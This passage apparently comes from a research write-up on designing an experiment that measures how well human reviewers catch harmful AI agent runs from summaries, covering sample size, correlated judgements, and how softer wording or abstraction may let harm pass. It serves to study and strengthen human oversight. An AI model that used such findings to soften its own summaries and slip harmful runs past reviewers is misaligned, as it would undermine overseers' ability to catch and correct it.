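Hossain and colleagues had 120 such judgements per group. Even if all 120 had been independent, a study of that size would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%.

The formula assumes that each judgement is independent, as it would be if 290 people judged one harmful run each. If one reviewer judges ten, the answers tend to resemble one another, because a trusting person lets most runs pass and a suspicious one flags most of them. Ten answers from her therefore reveal less about reviewers in general than single answers from ten people. The usual correction multiplies n by

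1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of harmful runs each reviewer judges and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same reviewer. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The experiment then needs about 812 judgements per group, from 82 reviewers. If one run in ten were harmful, each of them would read 100 summaries, which would take 50 minutes at half a minute each.

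A study could test all three changes (softer wording, length and abstraction) with about 21 reviewers for each of the eight versions, or 168 in all, rather than 82 per version, because each change appears in half of the versions. Testing whether softer wording does more damage in an abstract summary than in a concrete one would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size. The larger study might still be worthwhile, since the euphemism experiments suggest that a label matters most when readers have few other facts.

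The runs also need to include different kinds of harm. If every harmful case were a power cut, the results might apply only to utilities, even with many participants.

Researchers should record how long reviewers take. They should also give a further group access to the trajectory and record how often those reviewers open it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A summary format could likewise achieve a high hit rate only because everyone who reads the summary then opens the trajectory.
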